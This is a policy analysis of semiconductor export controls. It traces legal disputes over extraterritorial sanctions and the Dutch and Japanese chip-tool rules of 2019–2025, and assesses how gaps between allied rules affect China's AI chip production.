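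The European Community (1982), the forerunner of the EU, argued in a formal protest on August 12 that the June rules failed on all four. The Hague District Court considered the question on September 17 in a dispute between two companies, later published as *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1992).

The facts were simple, as Quimbee's summary of the case sets them out. CEP, a French company, had ordered 2,400 strings of geophones (ground-vibration sensors used in oil and gas exploration) for delivery to the Soviet Union. The seller, Sensor, was a Dutch company with an American parent. It agreed to the sale and then refused to deliver, because of the June embargo. CEP asked the court to enforce the contract, so the judges had to decide whether American export law should excuse a Dutch company from a sale to a French one. They considered the possible grounds in turn:

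- **Nationality.** The American rule applied to Sensor because Americans owned it. But a company normally takes its nationality from the country where it is incorporated, and Sensor was incorporated in the Netherlands.
- **Protection.** The court accepted that the United States could act against foreign conduct that endangered its national security or creditworthiness. A foreign-policy aim, such as punishing Moscow over Poland, was not enough.
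- **Effects.** The court could not see how shipping geophones from the Netherlands to the Soviet Union would have direct and unlawful effects inside the United States.

With no valid ground left, the court gave the embargo no effect and held Sensor to its contract.

The reasoning is strong on effects and reasonable on nationality, although the law on nationality was less settled than the Europeans claimed. The European Community relied on the 1970 *Barcelona Traction* judgment, in which the International Court of Justice gave most weight to a company's place of incorporation and registered office. Appleton points out that the court also said in that judgment that no absolute test had found general acceptance. Washington had weakened its own case under the protective principle by issuing the June rules under the foreign-policy section of its export law, when it could have tried the national-security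 section.

The judgment could make Sensor deliver, but it couldn't stop the Commerce Department from punishing Sensor afterwards. American courts didn't protect companies either. Dresser twice asked a federal court in Washington to suspend the order against its French subsidiary. The court refused both times without deciding whether the United States had jurisdiction, and the case became moot when Reagan lifted the sanctions.

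ASML and Tokyo Electron are not American subsidiaries, so the part of *Sensor* about ownership matters less to them. The chip-tool FDPRs depend instead on American technology, a basis the European Community also rejected in 1982: "Goods and technology do not have any nationality." Ruys and Ryngaert still broadly agree, arguing that an American item loses its legal connection to the United States once it has been exported and built into a foreign product, unless the export licence came with a promise about its final use.

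The American position has improved under the protective principle, because the United States now defends its chip-tool controls as national security measures, citing the military uses of advanced chips and AI. A judge who followed *Sensor* would therefore have to ask whether the security claim was genuine, which courts are usually reluctant to do. Appleton warned in 1984 that the principle might have no limit if states could define national security as they liked. If a Chinese fab sued ASML in a Dutch court over an undelivered machine, *Sensor* would help the fab but might not win it the case, and would not help if the Dutch government had itself refused the export licence.

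### Toshiba and Kongsberg, 1987

The next big dispute involved rules that the allies had accepted. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics group Toshiba, had sold the Soviet Union advanced machine tools with computerised controllers from Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker. The Soviets used them to machine quieter propellers, which made their submarines harder for Western navies to track. The sales broke CoCom's rules and became a public scandal in 1987.

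Japan arrested and prosecuted two senior executives and toughened the penalties in its export law. Neither Japan nor Norway argued that Washington had overreached, but Congress still punished the companies in 1988 by banning imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm for three years.

The United States had a much stronger case here than in 1982, because the sales were already illegal in the exporting country and the harm was military and easy to explain. Japan could enforce its own law without conceding that American law applied in Japan. Some current cases are similar, such as when a toolmaker's customer lies about where a machine is going. But much of the dispute over chip tools concerns sales and servicing that Dutch or Japanese law allows, so the United States has to persuade those governments to change their laws before it can ask for better enforcement.

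### Why Europe's blocking law did not stop firms leaving Iran

The pipeline affair seems to have made Washington more careful for a while. The Oil & Gas Journal's *U.S. petroleum firms hit hard by Washington's unilateral sanctions* quotes a report in which American manufacturers attribute Washington's relative restraint in the late 1980s to the affair and the failed grain embargo of 1980. That restraint ended in 1996, when Congress passed laws to penalise foreign companies for certain business with Cuba, Iran and Libya. Lawyers call such measures secondary sanctions because they target trade between the sanctioned country and third countries.

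The EU responded in November 1996 with the Blocking Statute, which applies only to foreign laws listed in its annex. Article 4 denies recognition in the EU to foreign court rulings and official decisions that enforce those laws (Willkie, *European Court of Justice issues judgment interpreting EU Blocking Statute*, 2022). Article 5 prohibits EU companies from complying with the listed laws, though the European Commission can authorise exceptions (Elvinger Hoss, *Foreign sanctions*, 2022). Article 6 gives companies a right to compensation for losses the laws cause.

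In 2018, the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored its sanctions. The EU added the restored measures to the annex of its blocking statute, but European companies left Iran anyway. Ruys and Ryngaert list Renault and Citroën, which had joint ventures there; Scania, which had set up a bus factory; and Siemens, which had agreed to transfer technology. The Dutch law firm Kneppelhout observes in *Risk of violating US sanctions as a ground for force majeure* (2021) that companies with American interests choose in practice to follow American sanctions.

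A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a European company sells €20 million a year in Iran and €2 billion in the United States. If it stays in Iran, it has a 5% chance of losing a year's American sales, an expected loss of €100 million. If it leaves, it loses €20 million and may face a European fine. On sales alone, staying makes sense only if the expected fine exceeds €80 million, and nobody in Europe was threatening firms with penalties on that scale.

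The American threat was also more believable. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay $8.9 billion for breaking American sanctions, mostly by moving money for sanctioned clients through the United States and hiding their identities. Large energy contracts are usually in dollars, so banks that handle them need access to the American financial system. Some companies avoided even lawful business with Iran because they weren't sure what the rules allowed. The promised compensation was hard to collect because the US government had often caused the loss, and it can claim immunity from lawsuits in European courts.

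The EU's top court first interpreted the statute in *Bank Melli Iran v Telekom Deutschland*. Telekom had cut off the telephone and internet services that Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under American sanctions, needed to run its German branch. In November 2018 a Hamburg court ordered Telekom to keep the service running until the normal notice period expired. Bank Melli wanted the termination annulled, and a higher Hamburg court referred the question to the EU court. Telekom's parent group earned about half its turnover in the United States. Lupicinio's *Judgment of the Court of Justice on Case C-124/20* describes the German judges' worry that neither compensation nor an authorisation from the Commission would adequately protect a company from economic loss.

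The EU court ruled on December 21, 2021 that the ban on complying with listed American laws applies even if no American authority has ordered the company to comply. A company may normally end a contract without explaining why, but if the evidence suggests at first sight that it did so to comply with one of those laws, it must prove that it had another reason. If it cannot, a national court can annul the termination, unless this would do the company disproportionate harm. In weighing that harm, the court should consider whether the company had asked the European Commission for permission to comply. Steptoe's *First Court of Justice judgment to interpret EU Blocking Statute* calls the ruling more nuanced than the opinion of the court's adviser, the Advocate General.

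*Bank Melli* gave the EU statute some force in private lawsuits, but its proportionality test helps the companies with the most to lose in America, which are also the ones Washington can most easily pressure. Britain and France avoided this problem in 1982 by directly ordering particular companies to deliver particular goods. Under the EU statute, each firm makes its own choice, and enforcement depends on an abandoned customer or a national authority objecting.

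The statute would not currently help a toolmaker resist American chip controls, because its annex, which the EU expanded in 2018, covers American measures on Cuba and Iran but not the Export Administration Regulations. The EU could add them, but the legal duty to keep selling would then apply to machines that a member state might want to restrict. Europe's position on secondary sanctions has also become less clear. *Secondary Sanctions after Russia's Invasion of Ukraine* (Ruys, Ryngaert and Rodríguez Silvestre, 2024) examines how far the EU has moved from its old opposition as it tries to stop foreign companies from helping Russia evade European sanctions.

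The commercial stakes also differ. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Meeting the challenge of secondary sanctions* predicted that states would use Europe's economic ties against it to target countries that matter more to its economy than Iran, such as China. Most European firms could leave Iran without much damage to the rest of their business. For a toolmaker with large sales in China, the €20 million in the calculation above could become several billion, and leaving would no longer be the obvious choice. But the toolmaker may also need American parts to build machines for all its other customers, and a European blocking law can't supply those parts.

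## What did the Netherlands and Japan agree to between 2019 and 2025?

The Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding with the United States on chipmaking tools in January 2023, but the three governments never released it, and neither ally has published any other agreement with Washington on the subject. Both wrote their own regulations and presented them as national decisions. Washington in turn exempted countries that control the same machines from some of its rules. The coalition rests on the unreleased understanding and these separate national regulations.

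### The EUV licence that ran out

The Dutch government kept EUV machines out of China without writing a new rule. The machines were already on the Wassenaar control lists, so ASML needed a Dutch licence to export them. It obtained one for a Chinese customer, which press reports identified as SMIC, but the licence expired in mid-2019 and the government did not renew it. No minister announced a ban, but ASML kept waiting for an answer and never shipped the machine to China.

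The same reports described months of American lobbying against the sale. Laurens Dassen, an opposition member of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, later made a sharper complaint to the trade minister, Reinette Klever (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Dassen*, 2024). He said Washington pressed the Dutch to stop EUV exports while American companies kept selling China advanced etchers, which Chinese fabs combined with older ASML machines to make advanced chips. He also said the United States controlled those etchers in October 2022 only after Dutch companies had pushed for equal treatment. Klever declined to discuss talks with other governments. Dassen offered no evidence about the Dutch lobbying, but the dates fit the rest of his complaint, since the broad American controls on tools for advanced Chinese fabs came more than three years after the EUV licence expired.

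On December 18, 2020, the Dutch cabinet also adopted its own framework for judging exports of chip technology. Trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher described it two years later in a letter to parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2022). The framework had three goals: to keep Dutch goods out of weapons and other unwanted uses, to avoid unwanted strategic dependencies, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership and Western standards. Under the last two, an official could object to a sale even if the buyer was a purely civilian fab. The framework came too late to explain the EUV decision, but it gave The Hague reasons to restrict tools well before Washington's next big request.

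### October 2022 and the January understanding

On October 7, 2022, the United States imposed its controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools without waiting for its allies. In her letter, Schreinemacher called the measures unilateral and explained that they affected Dutch companies indirectly, through their American subsidiaries and American staff. Her government asked Washington for clearer rules and for talks about side effects on competition. BIS later allowed individual Americans to keep working for Dutch and Japanese toolmakers. Overall, the controls favoured the allies' toolmakers, because American toolmakers had lost their most advanced Chinese customers, while ASML and Tokyo Electron could still sell to those customers under Dutch and Japanese law.

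On December 12, 2022, the newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad reported a deal to restrict chip technology exports to China. Two members of parliament asked whether this was true and what the Netherlands would get in return. The ministers answered on December 20 that the talks were confidential and that no change of policy was at issue for the moment (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van de leden Hammelburg en Sjoerdsma*, 2022).

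American, Dutch and Japanese officials met in Washington on January 27, 2023. According to press reports, they agreed on an outline under which the Netherlands would restrict some immersion DUV machines and Japan would restrict comparable Japanese tools. They issued no text or joint statement. Table.Media's *Netherlands join chip sanctions* (2023) describes rumours that circulated from January until Schreinemacher confirmed the Dutch part on March 8.

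Schreinemacher's letter to parliament that day, the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023), comes closest to an official acknowledgement. She wrote that the cabinet had decided on more controls because of technological developments, and that talks with international partners had also shown the need for some specific national measures. She did not name the partners or mention any promise to them. DutchNews.nl's *Dutch slap further restrictions on chip technology exports* (2023) said the cabinet was apparently responding to American pressure, and nothing in the letter rules that out. Schreinemacher preferred a Wassenaar control and promised to propose one, but she thought it unlikely to succeed because Russia could block it, so the Netherlands would write its own list in the meantime.

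ChinaTalk reports that Congress presents the MATCH Act as a response to allies who did not keep their commitments. Because the text of the understanding is not public, outsiders cannot check whether those commitments ever included servicing or parts. The regulations that the Netherlands and Japan later adopted did not ban servicing, so the three governments may have left it out of the understanding or left it vague.

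### Japan's 23 items

Japan's rules took effect first, on July 23, 2023. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) had announced them on March 31. They added 23 kinds of equipment to Japan's control list: 11 for deposition, four for lithography, three for etching, three for cleaning, and one each for heat treatment and inspection. The list was broader than the first Dutch one because Japanese companies make more kinds of tools.

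METI amended a ministerial ordinance under Japan's general law on foreign trade, so parliament did not have to vote. The ordinance requires a licence for every destination, but METI made licensing easier by letting one licence cover many shipments to 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. China is not on that list, so exporters have to apply separately for each sale to a Chinese fab. In April 2024, METI announced further controls on a few items, including electron microscopes for analysing chips and technology for gate-all-around transistors, a design found in the newest chips.

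### The Dutch regulation

The Dutch regulation prohibits companies from exporting advanced chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands without a licence from the trade minister. Schreinemacher published it in the Staatscourant, the government gazette, on June 30, 2023, as the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), and it took effect on September 1. It relies on Article 9 of the EU's dual-use regulation, which lets a member state, for reasons of public security or human rights, control goods that are not on the common list. Commercial advantage is not a permitted reason, so Schreinemacher justified the rule on the grounds that advanced chips could contribute to weapons, and her explanation did not mention the cabinet's goal of technological leadership.

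An exporter must name the buyer, the final user and the destination, and customs can ask for the sales contract. The Dutch minister can attach conditions to a licence or withdraw it for reasons of foreign or security policy. ASML disclosed at the start of 2024 that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for two of its advanced immersion models. The rules cover only exports from the EU, so ASML can ship a machine to a fab in Ireland without a licence.

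The first list covered lithography equipment, three kinds of deposition equipment, pellicles (thin membranes that protect EUV masks from dust), the machines that make pellicles, and related software and technical information. The deposition entries matter to ASM International, a smaller Dutch toolmaker that the trade publication Computable also names as affected.

The regulation's formula for the smallest feature a lithography machine can print sets k₁ at 0.25, the theoretical limit for a single exposure. A machine needs a licence if the result is 45 nanometres or less and the machine also passes an accuracy test.

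| Machine | k₁ | Calculation | Result | At or below 45 nm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, Dutch list | 0.25 | 193 × 0.25 ÷ 1.35 | 36 nm | Yes |
| Immersion DUV, older Wassenaar formula | 0.35 | 193 × 0.35 ÷ 1.35 | 50 nm | No |
| Best dry DUV, Dutch list | 0.25 | 193 × 0.25 ÷ 0.93 | 52 nm | No |

The Dutch changed one constant to bring immersion machines under export control without covering dry machines, which have no water between lens and wafer. The accuracy test measures overlay, or how precisely a machine places a new pattern on top of one it printed earlier. Multiple patterning depends on good overlay. The 2023 list covered only machines with an overlay error of 1.50 nanometres or less, so some older immersion models were not controlled.

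Schreinemacher expected companies to apply for 24 licences at the start and about 20 a year after that. That is few for an industry this large, although a single licence can cover more than one machine.

### How two older machines moved from Washington to The Hague

The Dutch controls did not cover ASML's NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i machines. In October 2023, BIS brought them under its zero de minimis threshold, so ASML needed American permission to ship them to fabs making advanced chips. Under the equivalence exemption, the Netherlands could end that requirement by controlling the machines itself.

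On September 6, 2024, Klever extended Dutch export controls to immersion machines with an overlay error above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres. Her amendment, Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024), only had to add an entry to a Dutch annex, so no treaty was needed. ASML announced that it would now apply to The Hague instead of Washington for export licences for the two models affected.

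Klever publicly attributed the change to a better understanding of what the older machines could do. She expected nine extra licence applications at first and five a year afterwards. The amendment took effect the day after publication, which she said would spare the industry considerable disadvantages. She did not mention the American licence requirement that ASML was escaping. When members of the governing VVD party asked about Washington's role, she replied, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Kamminga en Martens-America* (2024), that the Netherlands had intensive contact with many countries, including the United States.

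Both governments gained from the transfer. The United States got a wider licence requirement, because the Dutch rule covers sales to any buyer outside the EU, while the American claim had applied only to machines for advanced production. The Netherlands gained the power to decide on each sale, and the American exemption does not oblige it to refuse any.

### The exemption of December 2024

The exemptions from the American chip-tool rule of December 2, 2024 reflect the same bargain on a larger scale. IO+'s *US-China chip war* (2024), citing the Financial Times, reported that the Netherlands was exempt because it had already set its own restrictions. The legal authority that BIS cited sets a weaker condition, which even countries that make no advanced chipmaking tools, such as Iceland, could meet.

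For the Netherlands and Japan, the order of events supports the newspaper's version. Both had written national controls before BIS drafted the exemption, and the Dutch had extended theirs three months earlier. The Dutch extended theirs again on January 15, 2025, six weeks after the American rule. The Government of the Netherlands' *Klever* (2025) attributed that change to increased security risks from uncontrolled exports of the equipment. In answers to parliament on December 18, Klever had maintained that the Netherlands decides on export controls independently (Tweede Kamer, 2024).

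None of this proves that the Dutch promised the January extension in return for the exemption. They did not need to promise anything in secret, because the equipment FDPR openly exempted even unlisted countries with equivalent controls. But a listed country's exemption does not depend on keeping those controls. If the Dutch repealed their regulation, their companies would stay exempt until BIS amended the list.

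The January extension, Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025), took effect on April 1, 2025. It added inspection and measuring tools, more kinds of deposition and cleaning equipment, and software that improves the patterns on DUV masks. It also covered equipment that raises the output of a controlled lithography machine by 1% or more. Before that, a Chinese fab could have bought a machine in 2022 and later made it faster with uncontrolled hardware.

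On November 15, 2025, the more advanced immersion machines, the EUV pellicles and the three original deposition entries moved from the Dutch list to the EU's common list, as Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) sets out. Together they are almost exactly the Dutch list of 2023. The controls the Dutch added in 2024 and 2025, including those on older immersion machines, remained national. A company exporting one of those older machines from another EU country would fall outside the Dutch rule unless that country chose to apply it too. Schreinemacher had doubted in 2023 that many would, since few member states make such equipment.

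### Why neither country names China

Derk Jan Eppink, a member of the Dutch parliament, asked Schreinemacher in March 2023 why her letter on the new controls had not mentioned China. She replied, in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Eppink* (2023), that Dutch export policy is country-neutral. Officials assess each application individually, considering the product, final user and destination, because the risk differs between buyers in the same country. Japan's trade minister likewise denied that the controls on the 23 items were aimed at any particular country, although METI does distinguish between countries by making licensing easier for 42 destinations.

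Writing the rules this way has a practical benefit, because a licence requirement for every destination also covers a machine that a middleman orders for a fab in a third country. But fear of Chinese retaliation probably mattered more. In April 2023, after a warning from China, Schreinemacher (2023) reminded parliament that Dutch trade with China had been worth €73 billion in 2021 and promised to keep explaining the measures to Chinese officials. CSIS also describes the Dutch and Japanese steps as discreet and says both governments were trying to limit retaliation.

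Neutral wording may also help in a trade dispute, because a rule that treats all non-EU buyers alike on paper gives China less to object to than one that names China in its title. China filed a complaint against the American controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. The Dutch ministers noted at the time that trade law allows exceptions for national security, and declined to speculate about a complaint against the Netherlands.

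The drawback is that nobody outside the government can tell how strict the rule is, because two licensing officers could apply the same Dutch list and one could approve nearly every Chinese order while the other refused them all. Klever would not tell parliament how many licences for spare parts in China were in force or about to expire. She insisted that the measure controls exports and does not restrict them, which describes the text accurately but gives little indication of the outcome. Anyone in Washington who suspects leniency can judge only from sales figures.

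### The three regimes at the end of 2025

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Country-wide control on the most sensitive tools; a wider range for some buyers | Immersion DUV and listed deposition, cleaning and inspection tools, to any buyer outside the EU; EUV under the EU list | The 23 items of 2023 and later additions, with easier licences for 42 destinations |
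| Named buyers | Entity List, with extra limits on foreign tools for footnote 5 companies | No public list for chip tools | No public equivalent of footnote 5 |
| Components | Parts for listed tools, and other controlled parts for Chinese toolmakers | Specially designed parts for listed production tools | No public control as broad as the American one on parts for Chinese toolmakers |
| Servicing | American companies need a licence at advanced Chinese plants | Allowed, but controlled parts, software and technology need a licence | Allowed, subject to licences for controlled items |
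| Nationals working abroad | "US persons" rule, with an exception for staff of many allied companies | No comparable rule for chip work | No comparable rule for chip work |

The three governments agreed most closely on tools. For older immersion machines, the Dutch requirement was even broader on paper than the American claim it replaced. They differed most on named buyers. The United States publishes the names of restricted buyers, while the Dutch assess them one application at a time. A Dutch company could ship a dry DUV machine from the Netherlands to a footnote 5 company without a licence from either government, because the machine was not on the Dutch list and the American rule exempted the shipment.

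Servicing is harder to classify than the table suggests. Klever told Dassen that the Netherlands already controlled it, because the specially designed parts, software and technology that engineers need all require licences. Since September 2024, this has also applied to the older immersion machines. ASML's continued work in advanced Chinese fabs is compatible with that control if the Dutch government has been granting the licences, and Klever stressed that a licence requirement does not mean a refusal. The control also has a gap, because the Dutch list of November 2025 has entries for the software and technology of lithography and deposition tools but none for those of inspection tools.

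Schreinemacher had told Eppink that fabs cannot easily move machines this large and complex, and that staff from the Netherlands always have to set them up, which requires export licences. On that view, keeping Dutch engineers involved in servicing gives the supplier some idea of where its machines are and some power over buyers who cheat. The American rules instead treat servicing as help for the fab. Each view is partly right, and the choice between them depends on whether the fab already makes advanced chips.

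The Dutch and Japanese rules are easy to change because ministers listed the tools by regulation, and the Dutch extension of 2024 took effect overnight. For listing tools, the record therefore does not support CSIS's argument that the two countries would need slow and difficult legislation to join a small group controlling DUV machines. A ban on all work by Dutch engineers in certain Chinese fabs could well need more than a new annex. Regulations can also be reversed easily. Schreinemacher gave the Dutch one no end date but noted that a minister could withdraw it if it was no longer needed.

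In 2026, the argument moved from the lists to the MATCH Act. ChinaTalk wrote that American tool controls had not been substantively updated since December 2024, though BIS had widened the Footnote 5 rule by August. Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, one of the two politicians who had asked in 2022 what the Netherlands would get for restricting its exports, was now the trade minister. On November 26, 2026, he told parliament that the MATCH Act went "way too far" (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). He said he would ask the American administration not to enforce it if it passed.

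## How much do the gaps between allied rules matter for AI computing power?

Dutch and Japanese rules have let Chinese fabs receive tools and servicing that American companies could not freely supply. These gaps helped China build the fabs that make its AI chips, but they explain only part of what those fabs can do. American rules permitted many similar sales, and in 2026 a shortage of fast memory limited China's AI chip output more than a shortage of lithography machines did.

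### What Chinese fabs bought

The House Select Committee on the CCP spent 11 months collecting sales figures from the five largest toolmakers and published its findings on October 7, 2025. The five companies sold China $38 billion of tools and services in their 2024 financial years, 66% more than in 2022. China provided 39% of their combined revenue, and as much as 44% of Tokyo Electron's, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025).

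These are company sales figures, not customs records, and the committee assumed they were accurate. They include tools for ordinary chips as well as advanced ones. Some toolmakers told the committee that part of the increase had little to do with export rules. They said customers elsewhere cut their orders in 2023, so they filled Chinese orders left over from 2021 and 2022.

The committee also counted sales to "restricted" companies, meaning companies on any of three US government lists, along with those companies' known affiliates. Only the Entity List restricts exports. The other two limit American investment or identify companies with military ties, so even an American toolmaker did not always need a licence to sell to a restricted company.

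| Seller | Sales in 2024 to companies already restricted |
|---|---|
| ASML | $2.98 billion |
| Tokyo Electron | $1.23 billion |
| Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together | $0.79 billion |

These sales came to $5 billion, or 13% of the $38 billion, and ASML and Tokyo Electron made 84% of them. The change in American sales to these companies is less clear. The committee's main text reports that they fell by 56% between 2022 and 2024, but a footnote seems to show that they grew by 16%.

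The difference between American and allied sellers almost disappears if the count includes companies that Washington restricted later. Companies on the lists by February 2025 provided 19% of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's worldwide revenue in 2024, and 20% of Lam's and KLA's. The committee left out Applied Materials, which had supplied its data on a different basis. American toolmakers were therefore selling heavily to the same kinds of buyers until Washington listed those buyers, and allied toolmakers could often keep selling to them afterwards.

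After EU trade ministers met on November 30, 2026, EU trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that the bloc's controls were effective and that there was "no leakage", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which cited POLITICO. If he meant that companies were not evading European law, his statement is consistent with the committee's findings. The committee objected to what Dutch and Japanese law allows. It did not look for illegal sales or accuse any toolmaker of making them.

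The committee's lithography figures make it hard to blame one country's rules for China's purchases. China bought 26% of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2022, 45% in 2023 and 70% in 2024. When the Dutch restricted the newest models, Chinese orders for two of them fell to zero, but orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The buyers said they wanted the older machines for ordinary chips. For most of that period only the United States controlled that model, and only for advanced fabs, so even if the allies' rules had matched perfectly, they would still have allowed sales for ordinary chips.

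Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, propose controlling lithography machines by what they can produce instead of what buyers say they will make. They also want governments to refuse lithography exports to anywhere in China by default and to restrict ASML's servicing of machines already there.

### Making advanced chips without EUV

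N+3, SMIC's most advanced process in mass production, shows what a fab can do with immersion machines. STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, took apart a Huawei phone chip made with N+3 and found silicon ridges about 32 nanometres apart in its transistors. Even at the theoretical limit, an immersion machine can print lines no closer than about 72 nanometres apart in one exposure.

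The measurements suggest that SMIC closes the difference with a kind of multiple patterning that doubles the number of lines twice:

1. The lithography machine prints lines 128 nanometres apart.
2. A deposition tool coats them with a thin film, and an etcher removes the film from the flat surfaces. This leaves a thin wall on each side of every line.
3. The fab removes the original lines. The walls that remain are 64 nanometres apart.
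4. The fab repeats the process on the walls, which gives lines 32 nanometres apart.

Further exposures cut these lines into the shapes the circuit needs. Deposition and etching tools do most of the work in the four steps, so American and Japanese machines matter here as well as Dutch ones.

The resulting chip has about 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC gets from N6, an older process that uses EUV. But SMIC needs more masks and more precise alignment to reach that density. STEEL Team and colleagues expect each further generation to cost more and leave less room for error.

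SMIC does not publish its yield, the share of chips that work, and nobody can measure it by taking one chip apart. A simple formula shows why yield matters so much for AI chips:

yield = e^(−defects per unit of area × chip area)

Large chips are more likely to contain a defect, and AI chips are very large. The research group Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work. With the same density of defects, only 12% of chips measuring 800 square millimetres would work. Huawei's 2025 AI chip, the Ascend 910C, uses pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres, and the same calculation gives 18% for that size. It gives 35% for the smaller pieces in the chip's successor, the Ascend 950 (about 400 square millimetres). Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably made the pieces smaller for this reason.

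### What parts and engineers add

Servicing affects how many hours a machine runs, how fast it works and how many good chips come off each wafer, and these effects multiply. Suppose a fab loses its supplier's support, and its machines then run 75% of the time instead of 90%, while yield falls from 50% to 40%. Together, these changes cut the fab's output of working chips by a third.

Estimates of the effect vary widely. TrendForce relays a prediction that China's immersion machines would deteriorate sharply within a year without ASML's routine maintenance. ChinaTalk has heard similar forecasts, and notes that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at customers' fabs. But an earlier ChinaTalk article, *Lithography*, says ASML's immersion machines can often run for months without maintenance and much longer without spare parts.

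Many of the engineers would also stay if ASML and Tokyo Electron left China. ChinaTalk explains that both companies hire field engineers there, often through subcontractors, and that fabs could employ them directly. Parts would be harder to replace. The lasers in immersion machines wear out, and the usual suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Japan's Gigaphoton. RSLaser, a Beijing company, might be able to supply substitutes.

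Chinese fabs are already working around the manufacturers by using secondary suppliers and independent engineers to upgrade the wafer stages, optics and sensors of older ASML machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines*, which cites the Financial Times. This makes a sudden shutdown less likely, but it does not show that these engineers could keep a whole fleet aligned precisely enough for 7-nanometre chips.

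In 2023 and 2024, ASML applied for American licences to send items to its Chinese repair subsidiaries and to SwaySure and SiEn, two fabs linked to Huawei. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Washington had approved none of the applications it reviewed. ASML could still support the same fabs from the Netherlands, subject to Dutch rules. No public data show how much support it gave, or how many chips the fabs made as a result.

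### How many AI chips China makes

Huawei makes most of China's own AI chips. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that it will produce 1.5 million in 2026, against about 6 million from Nvidia, the leading American designer. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. The full Epoch AI study, which their article summarises, puts Huawei's output at the equivalent of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, and Nvidia's at 23 million. On these estimates, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia.

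The main limit is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked DRAM chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix and America's Micron supply Nvidia. Epoch AI estimated where Huawei would get the memory for its 2026 chips:

| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably made in China | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
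| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips depend on foreign HBM that China stockpiled or smuggled. Only 16% use Chinese HBM, and that figure may be too high. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported on November 25 that no Chinese manufacturer was yet making HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping some without naming its source.

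All of these estimates are uncertain, and the smuggling figures are close to guesswork. For 2025, the US government put Huawei's production at no more than 200,000 AI chips, while SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, projected 805,000. Part of the difference may be that the government was estimating chips made in China, while SemiAnalysis included chips that used silicon made by TSMC in Taiwan.

For now, memory seems to limit AI chip production more than processor manufacturing does. In 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that large-scale Ascend production would need at most 20,000 wafers a month from SMIC, whose advanced capacity it conservatively put at 45,000. Phone chips and other companies' AI chips also use that capacity. Still, if the estimate is roughly right, a few more immersion machines at SMIC would not have produced many more AI chips in 2026.

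That will change as China makes more memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. Huawei's weaker processors would then become a bigger obstacle, and SMIC cannot improve them quickly without EUV. Lithography controls therefore matter more for output at the end of the decade than for output this year.

In the meantime, tool rules affect AI mainly through China's memory plants. The biggest belongs to CXMT, which bought from four of the five large toolmakers. CXMT could raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, according to a SemiAnalysis forecast that Epoch AI uses. To stack memory chips, a manufacturer etches tiny vertical holes through them for wiring. Epoch AI lists Lam's etchers for this job as controlled but Tokyo Electron's as uncontrolled, a clear gap between allied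 rules. Epoch AI also found that many of the machines that bond stacked chips together face no explicit controls from any country. Besi, a Dutch maker of these machines, got 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year.

### Where China's capacity came from

Gaps in Dutch and Japanese rules are one of four causes of China's progress. The others are stockpiling, American licences and loopholes, and the work of Chinese toolmakers.

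Stockpiling did the most to support Huawei's recent output. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in late 2024, before American controls took effect. Huawei also built up more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. It bought them through another company to get around export controls. Tighter Dutch or Japanese rules on chipmaking tools would not have stopped either purchase.

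American licensing decisions also helped SMIC. From 2021 to 2024, two toolmakers applied for 262 American licences to supply the company or its affiliates. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that Washington approved 149 of them, or 57%, and refused only 27. The rest were pending or were returned without a decision. The committee did not learn which tools the licences covered, but thought they were very unlikely to be the advanced ones.

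Washington was also slow to list new buyers. Lam's sales to companies that were already restricted fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024. Over the same period, its sales to all companies on the lists by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suspects that new companies, some tied to Huawei, were replacing listed ones.

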